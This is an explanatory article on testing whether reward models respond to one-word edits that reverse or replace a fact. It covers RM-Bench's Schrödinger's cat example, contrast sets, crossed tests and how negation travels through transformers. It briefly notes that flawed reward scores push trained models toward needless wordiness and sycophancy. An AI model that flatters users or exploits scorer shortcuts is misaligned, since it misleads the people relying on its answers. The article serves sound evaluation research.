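# Reward models and one-word edits that reverse meaning

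## What a reward model is and what changing one word tests

A reward model is a model trained to score responses to prompts, and its scores are meant to predict which responses people prefer. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots, use these scores in place of human judges because people cannot read and grade every answer produced in training. This works only if the score depends on the answer's content. To check this, one can change a single word in a correct answer to make it wrong, then score both versions. The edit barely changes length, formatting or tone, so if the score depends on content, the wrong version should score clearly lower.

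A *meaning-reversing edit* gives the response the opposite meaning, for example by changing "safe" to "unsafe". A *fact-replacing edit* swaps a correct name, number or concept for a wrong one without stating the opposite, such as changing 1896 to 1892.

### What goes in, what comes out and what the score is for

A reward model takes a prompt x followed by a response y and outputs a number, r = R(x, y). Developers usually start from a language model, which processes text as tokens (words or parts of words) and computes an internal state, a long list of numbers, at each one. They replace the part that predicts the next token with a small layer that converts the state at the last token into a score. A model that outputs only this number is a *scalar reward model*. Some versions compute several numbers before the final score. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used a layer that predicts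 five ratings of a response (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity), then combined three of them, with fixed weights, into a single score.

Developers use the score to choose among answers and to train language models. Choosing is simpler. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to one prompt, and the software keeps the answer with the highest score without changing the language model.

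Training changes the language model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable in future. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, write the quantity to maximise as

r(x, y) − η · KL

where KL measures how far the model has moved from its starting point and η sets the cost of moving. Selection can also feed training. Wang and colleagues had a model write ten answers to each of 20,000 prompts, paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, and trained the model to favour the high scorer.

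Errors in a reward model's scores affect the results both when the scores are used to choose among answers and when they are used to train a model. *BiasReducer* (2026), a method for correcting finished reward models without retraining them, provides some evidence of this. With corrected scores, needless wordiness and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) fell in both uses.

### Preference probability, reward gap and pairwise accuracy

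Many reward models learn from comparisons. An annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. To connect such choices with scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is

P = σ(r1 − r2), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The difference r1 − r2 is the *reward gap*. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 3 gives 95%, and a gap of −1 gives 27%.

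Training looks for scores that make the annotators' choices probable. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

L = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss is 0.05 when the model scores the right answer 3 points above the wrong one, 0.69 when it scores them equally, and 3.05 when it scores the wrong answer 3 points higher. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. It proves that adding the same amount to the score of every answer to one prompt leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the training data do not fix the overall level of scores for any prompt. As Wang and colleagues point out, a Bradley-Terry score of 4 on one question therefore need not mean a better answer than a score of 2 on another.

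Testers mostly report something cruder than a probability. *Pairwise accuracy* is the share of test pairs in which the better response gets the higher score:

accuracy = (pairs with r_better > r_worse) / (all pairs)

Random guessing scores 50%. RewardBench (2024), a widely used benchmark of 2,985 such pairs, uses this protocol, and *RightDiff* (2026) still follows it.

Accuracy ignores the size of the gap between scores, so it can be used to compare reward models whose scores are in different units. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) compared models that predict human ratings with models trained on the Bradley-Terry loss, and the best of each reached 93.0% and 92.7% on RewardBench. Reward models can also learn from preferences as ordinary classifiers, which generally did better than Bradley-Terry models on two data sets in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*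 (2024). The drawback of ignoring the gap is that a lead of 0.001 counts as much as a lead of 5.

### Schrödinger's cat in 2024

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, October 2024), a set of test pairs for reward models, gives three answers to a prompt about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat's life depends on the decay of a radioactive atom. The first answer, 24 words long, presents the cat as an illustration of quantum superposition. The second changes only "superposition" to "entanglement". This is a fact-replacing edit, and Liu and colleagues label the resulting answer wrong, though the label is open to some question because the cat and the atom in the story are entangled. The third answer keeps "entanglement" and adds seven words about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. The answers were scored by URM-LLaMa-3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter reward model that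 Lou and colleagues built on Meta's Llama 3.

| | Without the added phrase | With the added phrase |
|---|---|---|
| "superposition" | 4.48 | no score |
| "entanglement" | 4.47 | 4.66 |

The Bradley-Terry formula converts the 0.01 gap between the first two answers into a 50.2% chance that the correct one is preferred. Against the longer wrong answer, the gap is −0.18 and the chance drops to 45.5%.

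Those percentages are easy to compute, but this model's scores do not support them. Lou and colleagues trained it on HelpSteer2, in which people had rated each response from 0 to 4 on the five attributes, and the training reduced the squared difference between predicted and human ratings. The network began from the weights of an earlier reward model, but the layer that produces the ratings was new. LxzGordon, in *URM-LLaMa-3-8B*, the card that accompanies the published model (LxzGordon is the developers' account name), gives the weights that turn the five predictions into a score:

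score = 0.30 · helpfulness + 0.74 · correctness + 0.46 · coherence + 0.47 · complexity − 0.33 · verbosity

Lou and colleagues took these weights from earlier work, and no step adjusted the final score so that σ(gap) would match how often people prefer one answer to another. Getting real probabilities would require collecting human comparisons and fitting a multiplier k in P = σ(k × gap). Any positive k leaves the first comparison above 50% and the second below it, but how far above and below is unknown. For the companion model on Llama 3.1, Lou and colleagues instead added a layer that computes the weights and trained that layer on preference pairs. This model's scores spread much more widely. In the worked example in LxzGordon, *URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B*, one answer scores 2.33 and the other 12.44, so a gap of 0.01 or 1 is hard to interpret without knowing which model produced it.

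The cat scorer's results are better interpreted using the rating scale. An answer with the average human ratings in HelpSteer2 would score about 4.87, so all three cat answers are slightly below average. If the wrong word lowered only an answer's correctness rating, by one point, the score would fall by 0.74. Helpfulness would probably fall too, since the two ratings have a correlation of 0.94 in the human data, and a one-point drop in both would lower the score by 1.04. The observed drop was 0.01, equivalent to about one seventy-fourth of a correctness point. Because the published scores have only two decimals, the true drop could be anywhere between almost nothing and 0.02.

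Pairwise accuracy counts this comparison as a success, just as it would if the gap were 1.04. The same model scored 89.9% on ordinary test pairs from RewardBench in Lou and colleagues' own evaluation, so a model can have good overall accuracy even when changing this particular word barely affects its reward. Best-of-n selection would pick the right answer from the first two candidates, but a wrong one if the third were added. In RLHF, where the size of the reward matters, a difference of 0.01 does almost nothing to train the language model to write "superposition".

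The scorer did, however, respond to another small edit. Its model card includes a question about when the first Olympic Games took place, with "April 1896" scoring 3.67 and "April 1892" scoring 2.50. Changing one digit moved the score by 1.17, more than a hundred times the gap in the cat example. This may be partly because the date is the entire answer, while "superposition" is one word among 24. Developers choose model card examples to show the model working, and Liu and colleagues chose theirs to show a failure, so we can't tell from either example how often such a scorer detects a changed fact.

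Liu and colleagues attribute the 4.66 to the third answer's greater length, but the table lacks a score needed to support that conclusion. Adding the phrase to the "entanglement" answer raised its score by 0.19, but nobody reported a score for the "superposition" answer with the same phrase. If that answer had scored 4.67, the phrase would have added 0.19 to either answer, and the scorer would be nearly indifferent to the key word at both lengths. If it had scored 5.40, the longer correct answer would be well ahead of the longer wrong one, and the problem would be mainly with the short pair.

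Length remains a plausible explanation, but the three scores cannot establish it, and filling the cell would still not isolate it. The phrase adds seven words, but also a remark about the thought experiment that a reader might find useful. To separate the two, a tester would need other additions of the same length, some of them empty or irrelevant. Predicted verbosity also *lowers* the score in the model's formula, so if extra words raised it, they must have done so through the other four ratings. In HelpSteer2, longer responses were only very slightly more helpful overall (a correlation of 0.08). However, the average response there is about 1,490 characters, roughly ten times the length of the short cat answer, and a few more words may matter more in an answer that brief.

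The example is from 2024 and covers only one reward model and one prompt. It doesn't show how 2026 reward models would score the same three answers.

### What a single changed word takes away

The cat pair is hard mainly because style doesn't reveal the right answer, not because of the physics. Liu and colleagues note that in many older benchmarks, a stronger language model wrote the better response and a weaker model wrote the worse one. Such answers differ in facts, but also in length, vocabulary, layout and confidence of tone, so a scorer that has learned how strong models write can rank most of these pairs correctly without detecting which facts are true. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) exposes this problem by sorting test pairs according to whether length and formatting favour the correct answer, neither answer, or the wrong one. A scorer that relies on content should do well on all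 three groups, while one that relies on style will do well only on the first.

Testers can measure how well style alone predicts which responses are good. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) trains simple classifiers to tell good responses from bad ones without using their content. One classifier uses the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of". Another uses token count, average sentence length, vocabulary variety, punctuation density and number of sentences. If either does much better than chance, a reward model could also pass the benchmark by relying on style.

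Classifiers like these would have almost no way to tell the first two cat answers apart. Both answers are single sentences of 24 words, with the same function words and punctuation. "Superposition" is one letter longer than "entanglement", and the token counts may differ slightly. To score the second answer lower for the right reason, the reward model must connect the changed word to what the prompt asks about, detect that it is the wrong concept, and carry that difference through to a single number at the end of the text.

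Some shortcuts remain possible even when only one word changes. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward models' scores correlate with how probable a response is under one particular language model compared with others. The effect accounted for about 1% of the variance in reward ranks on average, and 4 to 16% for individual models, and it appeared in leading reward models as well as an older one. Changing a word also changes the probability of the text. "Superposition" is very common in sentences about Schrödinger's cat, so a reward model might score the sentence containing it higher just because the word is familiar there, and in this pair the familiar word is also the correct one.

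## How to build and score a one-word test

Linguists have long used *minimal pairs*, two words with different meanings that differ by a single sound, such as "bat" and "pat". Around 2020, two research groups applied the idea to software that answers questions about text. Both wanted to know whether a model had learned its task or only patterns that happened to predict the answers in its test set.

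### Minimal edits before reward models

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts edit existing test questions slightly so that the correct answer changed. They call each group of near-identical questions a *contrast set*. In one of their ten data sets, a model must decide whether a sentence about two photographs is true. A true sentence about two similarly coloured chow dogs becomes false if "two" changes to "three" or "chow dogs" changes to "cats". A leading model for this task scored 76.4% on the original questions and 61.1% on the edited ones.

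They also measured *contrast consistency*, the share of sets in which a model gets every question right, including the original. On the photograph task, the model's consistency was only 30.1%. The measure is strict because a model that answers "true" to every version gets the original right but fails the set.

The models' scores fell by 4.6 to 25.7 points across the ten data sets. To check whether the edited questions were harder, the researchers tested themselves on four of the data sets, using questions that other team members had edited. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, less than the models' scores did on the same data sets.

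Gardner and colleagues didn't use a model to choose their edits, because edits chosen to fool one model mostly reveal that model's quirks. They also point out that contrast sets can show that a model hasn't learned a distinction but not that it has, since nobody can write every possible edit. This limit also applies to one-word tests of reward models.

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid crowd workers to edit texts so that a new label became correct, while keeping each text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Simple classifiers trained on the original film reviews scored about 80% on other original reviews but 51% on rewritten ones, where guessing gives 50%. BERT, an early language model from Google, fell only from 87.4% to 82.2%.

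Their second task is closer to what a reward model does. A classifier takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise supports the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In one example, the premise is that a young man is laughing in front of a grill, which supports the hypothesis that a man is outside. After "grill" is changed to "chair", the premise neither supports nor contradicts the same hypothesis.

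BERT scored 72.2% on the original pairs and 39.7% on pairs with rewritten premises. A classifier given only the hypotheses scored 69.0% on the original pairs and 15.4% on the rewritten ones, well below the 34.6% from always predicting the most common label. Its score fell that low because each rewritten premise changed the label but left the hypothesis the same. If the premise is a prompt and the hypothesis is a response, this design can reveal a reward model that ignores the prompt when scoring responses.

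### Kinds of edit

The following examples use six kinds of edit.

| Edit | Correct response | Edited response | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Penguins cannot fly. | Penguins can fly. | meaning-reversing |
| Antonym | Sound travels faster in water than in air. | Sound travels slower in water than in air. | meaning-reversing |
| Quantifier | All mammals are vertebrates. | No mammals are vertebrates. | meaning-reversing |
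| Swapped roles | Jupiter is larger than Mars. | Mars is larger than Jupiter. | meaning-reversing |
| Name or number | Canberra is the capital of Australia. | Sydney is the capital of Australia. | fact-replacing |
| Code operator | `return age >= 18` (a check for adults) | `return age < 18` | meaning-reversing |

The kind of edit doesn't always determine how the meaning changes. Swapping the planets reverses the meaning because two planets can't each be larger than the other, but "Romeo loves Juliet" is still true with the names swapped. One of the quantifier changes Gardner and colleagues made was from "at least one" to "exactly one". That makes a statement more restrictive without reversing it, since both versions are true when there is exactly one. In the code example, replacing `>=` with `>` would change the result only for people who are exactly 18.

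The distinction between the two types of edit matters most for labelling. If an edit turns a correct response into its exact negation, the edited response must be wrong. An edit that replaces a fact may leave the response correct, because the new name or concept may also be acceptable, so someone has to check each one separately.

The two types can also test different knowledge. A scorer must have learned the date of the first modern Olympics quite precisely to detect that 1892 is wrong, but it needs much less knowledge to reject the claim that penguins can fly. A scorer could therefore do well on reversals and badly on replaced facts, and an average over both would hide the difference. Gardner and colleagues recommend recording the type of each edit when writing it. On their reading-comprehension test, one model scored 47.3 when they changed the order of events and 67.5 when they added a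 reasoning step.

### Contrast Instructions

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to reward models in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, using a benchmark called Contrast Instructions. Each item has two similar prompts and the response people preferred for each. In one item, the first prompt asks what RAM stands for in computing and the second asks what ROM stands for. The correct responses, "Random Access Memory" and "Read-Only Memory", are each wrong for the other prompt.

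Shen and colleagues built the items automatically from four collections of human preferences, covering question answering, translation, summarisation and paraphrasing. A separate language model converted each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then kept pairs of prompts whose lists had a similarity between 0.75 and 0.9, where 1 is the maximum. The lower limit kept the prompts similar, and the upper limit was meant to exclude pairs with the same meaning.

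The benchmark has two measures. With R as the reward model's score, x as a prompt and y as a response, they are:

response consistency = share of items where R(x_A, y_A) > R(x_A, y_B)

instruction consistency = share of items where R(x_A, y_A) > R(x_B, y_A)

Response consistency keeps the prompt fixed and changes the response, while instruction consistency does the opposite. Shen and colleagues trained reward models based on LLaMa-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, and averaged the results over the four collections.

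| | Response consistency | Instruction consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Reward models trained on one collection each | 53.6% | 49.4% |
| Reward model trained on all four | 53.0% | 48.8% |
| People | 82.8% | 81.7% |

The models that were each trained on a single collection averaged 75.6% on ordinary test pairs from that same collection. They usually scored the response people preferred above the other response to the same prompt, but their accuracy was close to chance when the alternative was a good response to a similar prompt.

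The human figures come from majority votes by three of the researchers on 100 items. Judging by these figures, some labels are debatable, as expected from how the items were made. In one paraphrasing item, both prompts report that EJ Manuel was the first quarterback chosen in the American football draft, so the response to either prompt could pass as a loose paraphrase of the other prompt. Still, the gap of about 30 points between people and models is too large for a few bad labels to explain.

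The instruction consistency result is harder to interpret. A reward model whose scores didn't depend on the prompt would give y_A the same score under both prompts and fail every item. The 49.4% result therefore means the prompts changed the scores, but in the right direction only about half the time. Shen and colleagues expected models to do worse on this measure because training compares responses, not prompts. Training also doesn't fix the overall level of scores for each prompt, so R(x_B, y_A) may be higher than R(x_A, y_A) just because prompt B gets higher scores in general.

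Contrast Instructions is also less controlled than a one-word test, because its responses can differ in length and tone as well as content. For a question about the three primary colours in subtractive colour models, the preferred response is a full sentence that repeats the word "subtractive". For additive models, it is "They're red, green, and blue." Neither measure uses the fourth score, R(x_B, y_B), which is needed to separate the effect of content on a reward model's scores from the model's general tendency to score one response higher.

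### The crossed test

A *crossed test* pairs two prompts with two near-identical responses, each right for one prompt and wrong for the other, and uses all four scores. In this invented example, one prompt asks what happens to the volume of water when it freezes, and the other asks the same about copper. Water expands, while copper contracts.

| | Score for "It expands" | Score for "It contracts" | Gap |
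|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 2.1 (right) | 1.6 (wrong) | 0.5 |
| Copper | 2.0 (wrong) | 1.7 (right) | 0.3 |

The gap here is always the score for "expands" minus the score for "contracts". The reward model scores "expands" higher for both water and copper, but it is the wrong answer for copper. A tester who asked only about water would see the right answer score 0.5 higher and might conclude that the reward model had learned the fact.

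To separate the two influences, suppose that "expands" gets a fixed bonus b regardless of the prompt, and that being right increases the gap in favour of an answer by c. Then:

gap for water = b + c = 0.5

gap for copper = b − c = 0.3

Adding the equations and halving the result gives b = 0.4, the scorer's bias toward the word "expands". Subtracting them and halving gives c = 0.1, its response to content. Most of the apparently good result for water therefore comes from the word itself.

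Pairwise accuracy would be 50% here, the same as for a scorer that does not respond to content. A scorer ranks both pairs correctly only if c is greater than the absolute value of b. The crossed test shows that this scorer does respond to content, but too weakly to overcome the word bonus.

It also avoids the problem with instruction consistency. Suppose the reward model gave every answer about copper an extra 0.5 points. "Expands" would then score 2.5 for copper and 2.1 for water, so it would fail the instruction consistency test, which it currently passes. The copper gap would still be 0.3, so b and c would not change.

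The calculation assumes that content has an equal effect under both prompts. If the scorer had learned about water but not copper, the word bonus might be 0.3 and the content effect 0.2 for water and zero for copper, which would produce the same four scores. Testers can reduce this problem by averaging over many pairs and using facts that are about equally well known, but they can't rule it out from one set of four scores.

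A reward model could also pass the crossed test by scoring familiar wording higher. The test cancels out a bonus the model gives "expands" everywhere, but not a bonus it gives the word only near "water".

### Comparing the gap with harmless changes

A scorer that responds to content may also respond to harmless changes in wording. Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2024), in *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set*, found that this sensitivity to wording had distorted an earlier test of whether language models process negation. In one example from that test, by Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022), the first sentence states that Jessica doesn't like to sail, and the model should not choose "sail" to fill the blank in a second sentence about what she likes to do.

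A large version of BERT chose the forbidden verb 3.3% of the time when the second sentence began "She likes to", and 96.3% of the time when it began "She really does like to". With the emphatic wording and a positive first sentence, the model repeated the verb 100% of the time. Adding emphasis therefore changed the result far more than removing the negation did, even though emphasis doesn't make the forbidden verb any more acceptable.

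Kletz and colleagues rebuilt the test with sentences that differ only in negation, then added controls. In one, "very" replaces "not" to test whether any adverb has a similar effect. In another, both sentences are negative, so repeating the verb makes sense again. The large BERT model passed the basic test but failed the controls.

A one-word test of a reward model can use a similar control. The tester makes meaning-reversing edits to a set of correct responses, then makes meaning-preserving edits of the same size to the same responses. If the reversing edit replaces one word, the control replaces one word with a synonym. If it adds "not", the control adds a harmless adverb. The *normalised gap* is then:

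D = mean of [R(x, y) − R(x, y_reversed)] / standard deviation of [R(x, y) − R(x, y_reworded)]

The standard deviation measures how much the change in score varies when the meaning stays the same. D = 2 means that reversing the meaning lowers the score by an average of twice this standard deviation.

With invented figures for two reward models:

| | Mean gap after reversal | Standard deviation after rewording | D |
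|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Model Q | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.2 |

Model Q's gap is five times larger than model P's, but its scores also change a lot when a rewording keeps the meaning the same. If the gaps after reversal follow a bell curve with the same spread as the changes after rewording, P would rank about 99.9% of pairs correctly and Q about 88%.

Raw gaps can't be compared between reward models because their scores have no common unit. Multiplying all of a model's scores by ten leaves its rankings unchanged but makes every gap ten times larger. D stays the same because its numerator and denominator both increase tenfold.

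Training also affects the scale. The Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling slightly as the gap grows between two responses that the model already ranks correctly, so longer training can spread the scores out. Some scorers, including the one that scored the cat answers, don't use this loss. Liu and colleagues also tested models trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Their scores compare how probable a response is under the trained model and under the original one. These comparisons add up over the response's tokens, so the size of the scores can depend on its length.

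D has two weaknesses. First, synonyms might lower scores by, say, 0.2 on average because the original writer had already chosen the most natural word. About 0.2 of Model P's 0.6 gap could then come from replacing a good word rather than from reversing the meaning. The standard deviation doesn't show this average drop, so testers should report it separately or subtract it from the gap. Second, D becomes unstable if rewording barely changes a reward model's scores, because dividing by a number close to zero can make a tiny gap look huge.

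### Four ways a test pair can go wrong

Some labels will be wrong. If a fraction e of the pairs have their labels reversed, independently of how the model scores them, the mean gap is multiplied by 1 − 2e. With 10% of labels reversed, the measured gap would be 80% of its true size, and a perfect scorer would get 90% accuracy.

Checking labels takes work. Kaushik and colleagues had three other workers review each sentence pair, and discarded about 9% of the data. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o put factual errors into its own answers to chat prompts, then asked people to confirm that the original answers were correct and the edited ones wrong. They started with 519 prompts and kept 183 according to their description of the process, but 129 according to their table of statistics.

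For code and mathematics, Liu and colleagues instead generated several answers to each prompt and used software tests or known solutions to find one that was right and one that was wrong. This makes the labels more reliable, but two separately generated answers may differ in many ways. Changing an operator in working code keeps the two versions nearly identical, and the tester can run the edited program to confirm that it fails.

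An edit can also put "not" somewhere unnatural, and a reward model may lower the score because of the awkward wording. Careful human editing reduces this problem but may not remove it. When Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to distinguish original film reviews from rewritten ones, it was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the sentence pairs, it did at most three percentage points better than always choosing the most common answer. Reward model testers can run the same check on their edited responses. They can also start half the pairs from a wrong response and edit it into a correct one, so that the edited response is wrong in only half the pairs.

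In longer responses, a changed word may contradict the rest of the text. In "Water contracts when it freezes, which is why ice takes up more space", a reward model could detect the contradiction without having learned anything about water. The test would then measure sensitivity to inconsistency rather than to facts. Changing the rest of the response to match would fix this, but would require editing more than one word. Short responses that state the key fact only once are less likely to have this problem.

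Lastly, the reward model may never have learned the fact. If it gives 1896 and 1892 the same score, the changed digit may have had no effect on its internal state, or the model may have registered the change without having learned which date is right. One solution is to put the necessary information in the prompt. A tester could invent two substances, state that one takes up more room as a solid and the other takes up less, and ask what happens to each when it freezes. "It expands" and "it contracts" would still form a crossed test, but the model would need only the information in the prompt. Invented substances also don't appear in familiar phrases. A model that passes this test may still miss factual errors when the prompt doesn't supply the facts.

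### Is "entanglement" wrong for Schrödinger's cat?

Whether the edited cat answer is wrong depends on physics. Liu and colleagues state that the experiment demonstrates superposition, not entanglement. They describe entanglement as a link between two particles where the state of one affects the other, and say it is not the core concept of the experiment.

The usual mathematical description includes both. *Schrödinger's Cat* (2016) gives the textbook state of the atom and cat after some time in the box, which in words is:

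state = a · (atom undecayed, cat alive) + b · (atom decayed, cat dead)

This is a superposition because it adds two possibilities together. It is also entangled if neither a nor b is zero, because no separate descriptions of the atom and the cat can reproduce the combined state. Concurrence, a standard measure of entanglement, equals 2|ab| here and reaches its maximum of 1 when both outcomes are equally likely.

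Entanglement was part of the story from the start. Schrödinger (1935), *The Present Status of Quantum Mechanics*, introduced the cat and included a section called "The Lifting of Entanglement". *The life and entangled adventures of Schrodinger's cat* (2023) says he also introduced the concept of entanglement in that article. Physics Today's *An optical analogue to Schrödinger's cat* (2019) says the thought experiment raised the possibility of entanglement between microscopic and macroscopic systems.

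Some physicists object to the common claim that the cat itself is in a superposition. Hobson (2016), in *Resolving Schrodinger's cat*, argues that the superposition is between two correlations: an undecayed atom with a living cat, and a decayed atom with a dead one. *Quantum Entanglement for Systems of Identical Bosons. I General Theory* (2015) explains that a suitable measurement of the atom, which the original experiment doesn't include, could put the cat alone into a superposition of alive and dead.

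There is still a reasonable case for preferring "superposition". Both answers say that the cat is "metaphorically both alive and dead until observed", which is how people usually explain superposition. In the edited answer, this follows the word "entanglement", so a reader could take it as a mistaken definition. A teacher might give that answer a lower mark even though the experiment does involve entanglement.

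"Less suitable" is therefore a fairer label for the edited answer than "wrong". A reward model that tracks content might reasonably give the two answers similar scores, so the gap of 0.01 is weaker evidence of failure than it would be if the edited answer were wrong. The gap could also come from a scorer that barely responds to the changed word, and one pair can't show which explanation is right.

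A crossed test would be hard to build with these two words. It would need a second prompt where "entanglement" is right and "superposition" is wrong, but an entangled state like the one above is always a superposition too. A better physics test would use words that can't both apply, such as "expands" and "contracts".

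## How a changed word reaches the score

A reward gap near zero, like the 0.01 between the two cat answers, can have several causes. The changed word may hardly affect the network's internal states, or it may change them in a way that makes no difference to the score. It may also have two larger effects on the score that cancel out. Telling these cases apart requires tracing the word's effects through the reward model.

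### From the edited token to the last one

Most reward models are transformers, the kind of network behind today's chatbots. A transformer has a stack of layers, and each layer updates the state at every token. A restriction called the *causal mask* makes each token's state depend only on that token and the ones before it. So if two responses to the same prompt first differ at token m, their states before m are identical in every layer.

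A scalar reward model computes its score from the state at the last token, usually a marker for the end of the response. Both responses end with the same marker, so its state is also identical before the first layer. Any difference has to come from earlier tokens through *attention*, the step that mixes information from other tokens into a token's state. In simplified form, attention adds a weighted average to the last token's state:

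a = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + α_T v_T

Here v_s is the information from token s, and the weights α add up to 1. If the edit changes only v_m, the average changes by α_m times the change in v_m. For example, if α_m is 0.01, the average changes by a hundredth of the change in v_m.

The changed word can also affect the score indirectly. In the cat answers, 19 words follow it, and the state at each of them can encode information about the changed word, which attention can then carry to the last token. The edit can change the attention weights as well.

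After the last layer, a *linear head* turns the final state h into a score. It multiplies each number in h by a fixed weight, then adds up the results and a constant:

r = w·h + constant

For two responses with final states h₁ and h₂, the constant cancels:

gap = w·(h₁ − h₂)

Real states contain thousands of numbers, but this invented example uses three to show how a gap can vanish. Let w = (2, 0, 1).

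| | h₁ − h₂ | Size of the difference | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The states barely differ | (0.02, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| The head gives the difference no weight | (0, 3, 0) | 3.00 | 0 |
| Two effects cancel | (1, 0, −2) | 2.24 | 0 |

In the second case, the word changes the final state a great deal, but only in a number that the head multiplies by zero. In the third, the first number might reflect that the answer is right, and the last might reflect a general tendency to score the wrong word higher.

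The formula also covers scorers that predict several ratings with a linear layer and combine them using fixed weights, because a weighted sum of linear outputs is still linear. In these scorers, changes in different ratings can also cancel each other. With the cat scorer's weights, a fall of 0.5 in predicted correctness and a rise of 0.77 in predicted complexity would change the score by −0.37 + 0.36, or about −0.01. That matches the observed change, but so would five ratings that hardly moved. Liu and colleagues give only the total score for each cat answer, so we can't tell which happened.

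### Scores partway through a response

A developer can apply the head at any token to get a running score. But training a standard reward model uses only the score at the last token, and nothing makes the earlier scores meaningful. The running score therefore may not fall at the wrong word, so it is not a reliable way to find where the reward model detected the error.

Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, measured how little a reward model's scores mean before the last token. He trained seven standard reward models on human and machine preferences, starting from Llama 3.1 8B and six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. The models ranked 83.9 to 93.5% of new pairs correctly from the score at the last token, but only 48.0 to 60.1% from the score halfway through each response, where guessing would give 50%.

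The running scores also jumped from one token to the next. In the Llama model, the average squared change was 9.18, which means a typical jump of about 3 points. A 3-point drop at a wrong word would therefore not stand out, even though a gap of that size means a 95% preference under the Bradley-Terry formula.

Nikulkov's remedy adds two terms to the training loss. If r_k is the score at token k and r_K is the score at the last token, they are:

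smoothness = Σ (r_(k−1) − r_k)²

lookahead = Σ (r_k − r_K)²

The smoothness term penalises squared differences between neighbouring scores, and the lookahead term penalises squared differences between each score and the final one. Nikulkov computed both for each response in a pair, multiplied the smoothness term by 0.1 and the lookahead term by 0.01, and added them to the Bradley-Terry loss. Training adjusts only the earlier score in each difference and treats the later one as fixed, so earlier scores move toward later ones without pulling the final score toward them.

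A squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average outcome. The score at token k therefore becomes an estimate of the average final score for responses that begin this way:

r_k ≈ average of r_K, given the prompt and the first k tokens

With these terms, halfway accuracy rose to between 57.6 and 88.9%, while accuracy at the last token stayed within 0.6 points of the standard model's. Halfway accuracy rose from 51.1 to 84.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 52.3 to 57.6% for Qwen3 1.7B.

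These results show that the first halves contained useful evidence that the standard scores didn't reflect. They don't show whether the standard models' states also contained that evidence, because the added terms changed the training of the whole network, not just the head.

In one of Nikulkov's examples, a fact-replacing edit, the prompt asks for the first ten Fibonacci numbers and the response is "0,1,1,2,3,5,10,13,21,34", with 10 in place of 8. The standard model's running score was noisy throughout. The modified model's score dropped sharply at the 10, then partly recovered as correct numbers followed.

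The causal mask keeps the later numbers out of the calculation, so the drop can't be a reaction to their inconsistency with 10. The earlier numbers are enough to show that 10 is wrong, because each Fibonacci number is the sum of the previous two. A date like 1892 can't be worked out from the preceding text, so the example is little evidence of how a scorer handles facts it must have learned beforehand. The accuracy figures come from ordinary preference pairs rather than one-word edits.

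For a one-word test, the modified scores would be most useful when compared between the original and edited responses. The two responses have identical running scores up to the edit. If the scores differed by 1.5 at the edited word and 0.2 at the end, the edit would have affected the score and later words would have reduced that effect. If the scores barely differed at any point, later words couldn't explain the small final difference.

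A running score predicts how the whole response will turn out rather than grading the words so far, and a response that starts with a mistake may go on to correct it. The estimates are approximate, and Nikulkov found them less accurate for shorter beginnings. The smoothness term also penalises a jump at an important word just as it does at a filler word. When he used it alone with a weight of 10, the Llama model's accuracy at the last token fell from 92.6% to 87.3%.

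### Negation inside language models

Adding "not" is the simplest edit that reverses meaning. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traces the effects of negation in language models, not reward models. The researchers wrote 162 questions and put each into four templates, giving 648 pairs of prompts. The prompts in a pair differ only in a negation such as "not" or "cannot", and each has its own correct one-word completion.

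The six models tested chose the right completion for 91.8 to 96.5% of the positive prompts, but only 45.2 to 57.6% of the negated ones. A typical error was completing "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird".

The models were nevertheless reacting to the negation. Let g be the model's preference for the completion that fits the negated prompt over the one that fits the positive prompt, measured as a difference between their logits (the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities). Zhou and colleagues used two measures:

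accuracy on negated prompts = share of pairs where g(negated) > 0

sensitivity = share of pairs where g(negated) > g(positive)

Suppose g is −4 for the positive prompt and −1 for the negated one. Negation has moved the preference three points in the right direction, so the pair counts toward sensitivity, but the model still chooses "bird". Sensitivity was between 95.1 and 97.8%, so negation moved the preference in the right direction in almost every pair, but in about half of those pairs the shift was too small to change the choice. A reward model would fail a crossed test in the same way if its preference for a word outweighed its response to content.

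Zhou and colleagues traced part of the problem to the later layers. In their account, attention first carries information about "not" to the concept it negates. The middle layers then combine the two into something like "a thing that can't fly" and carry the result to the last token. Attention in later layers works against this by favouring words that usually go with the concept, whether or not the prompt negates it.

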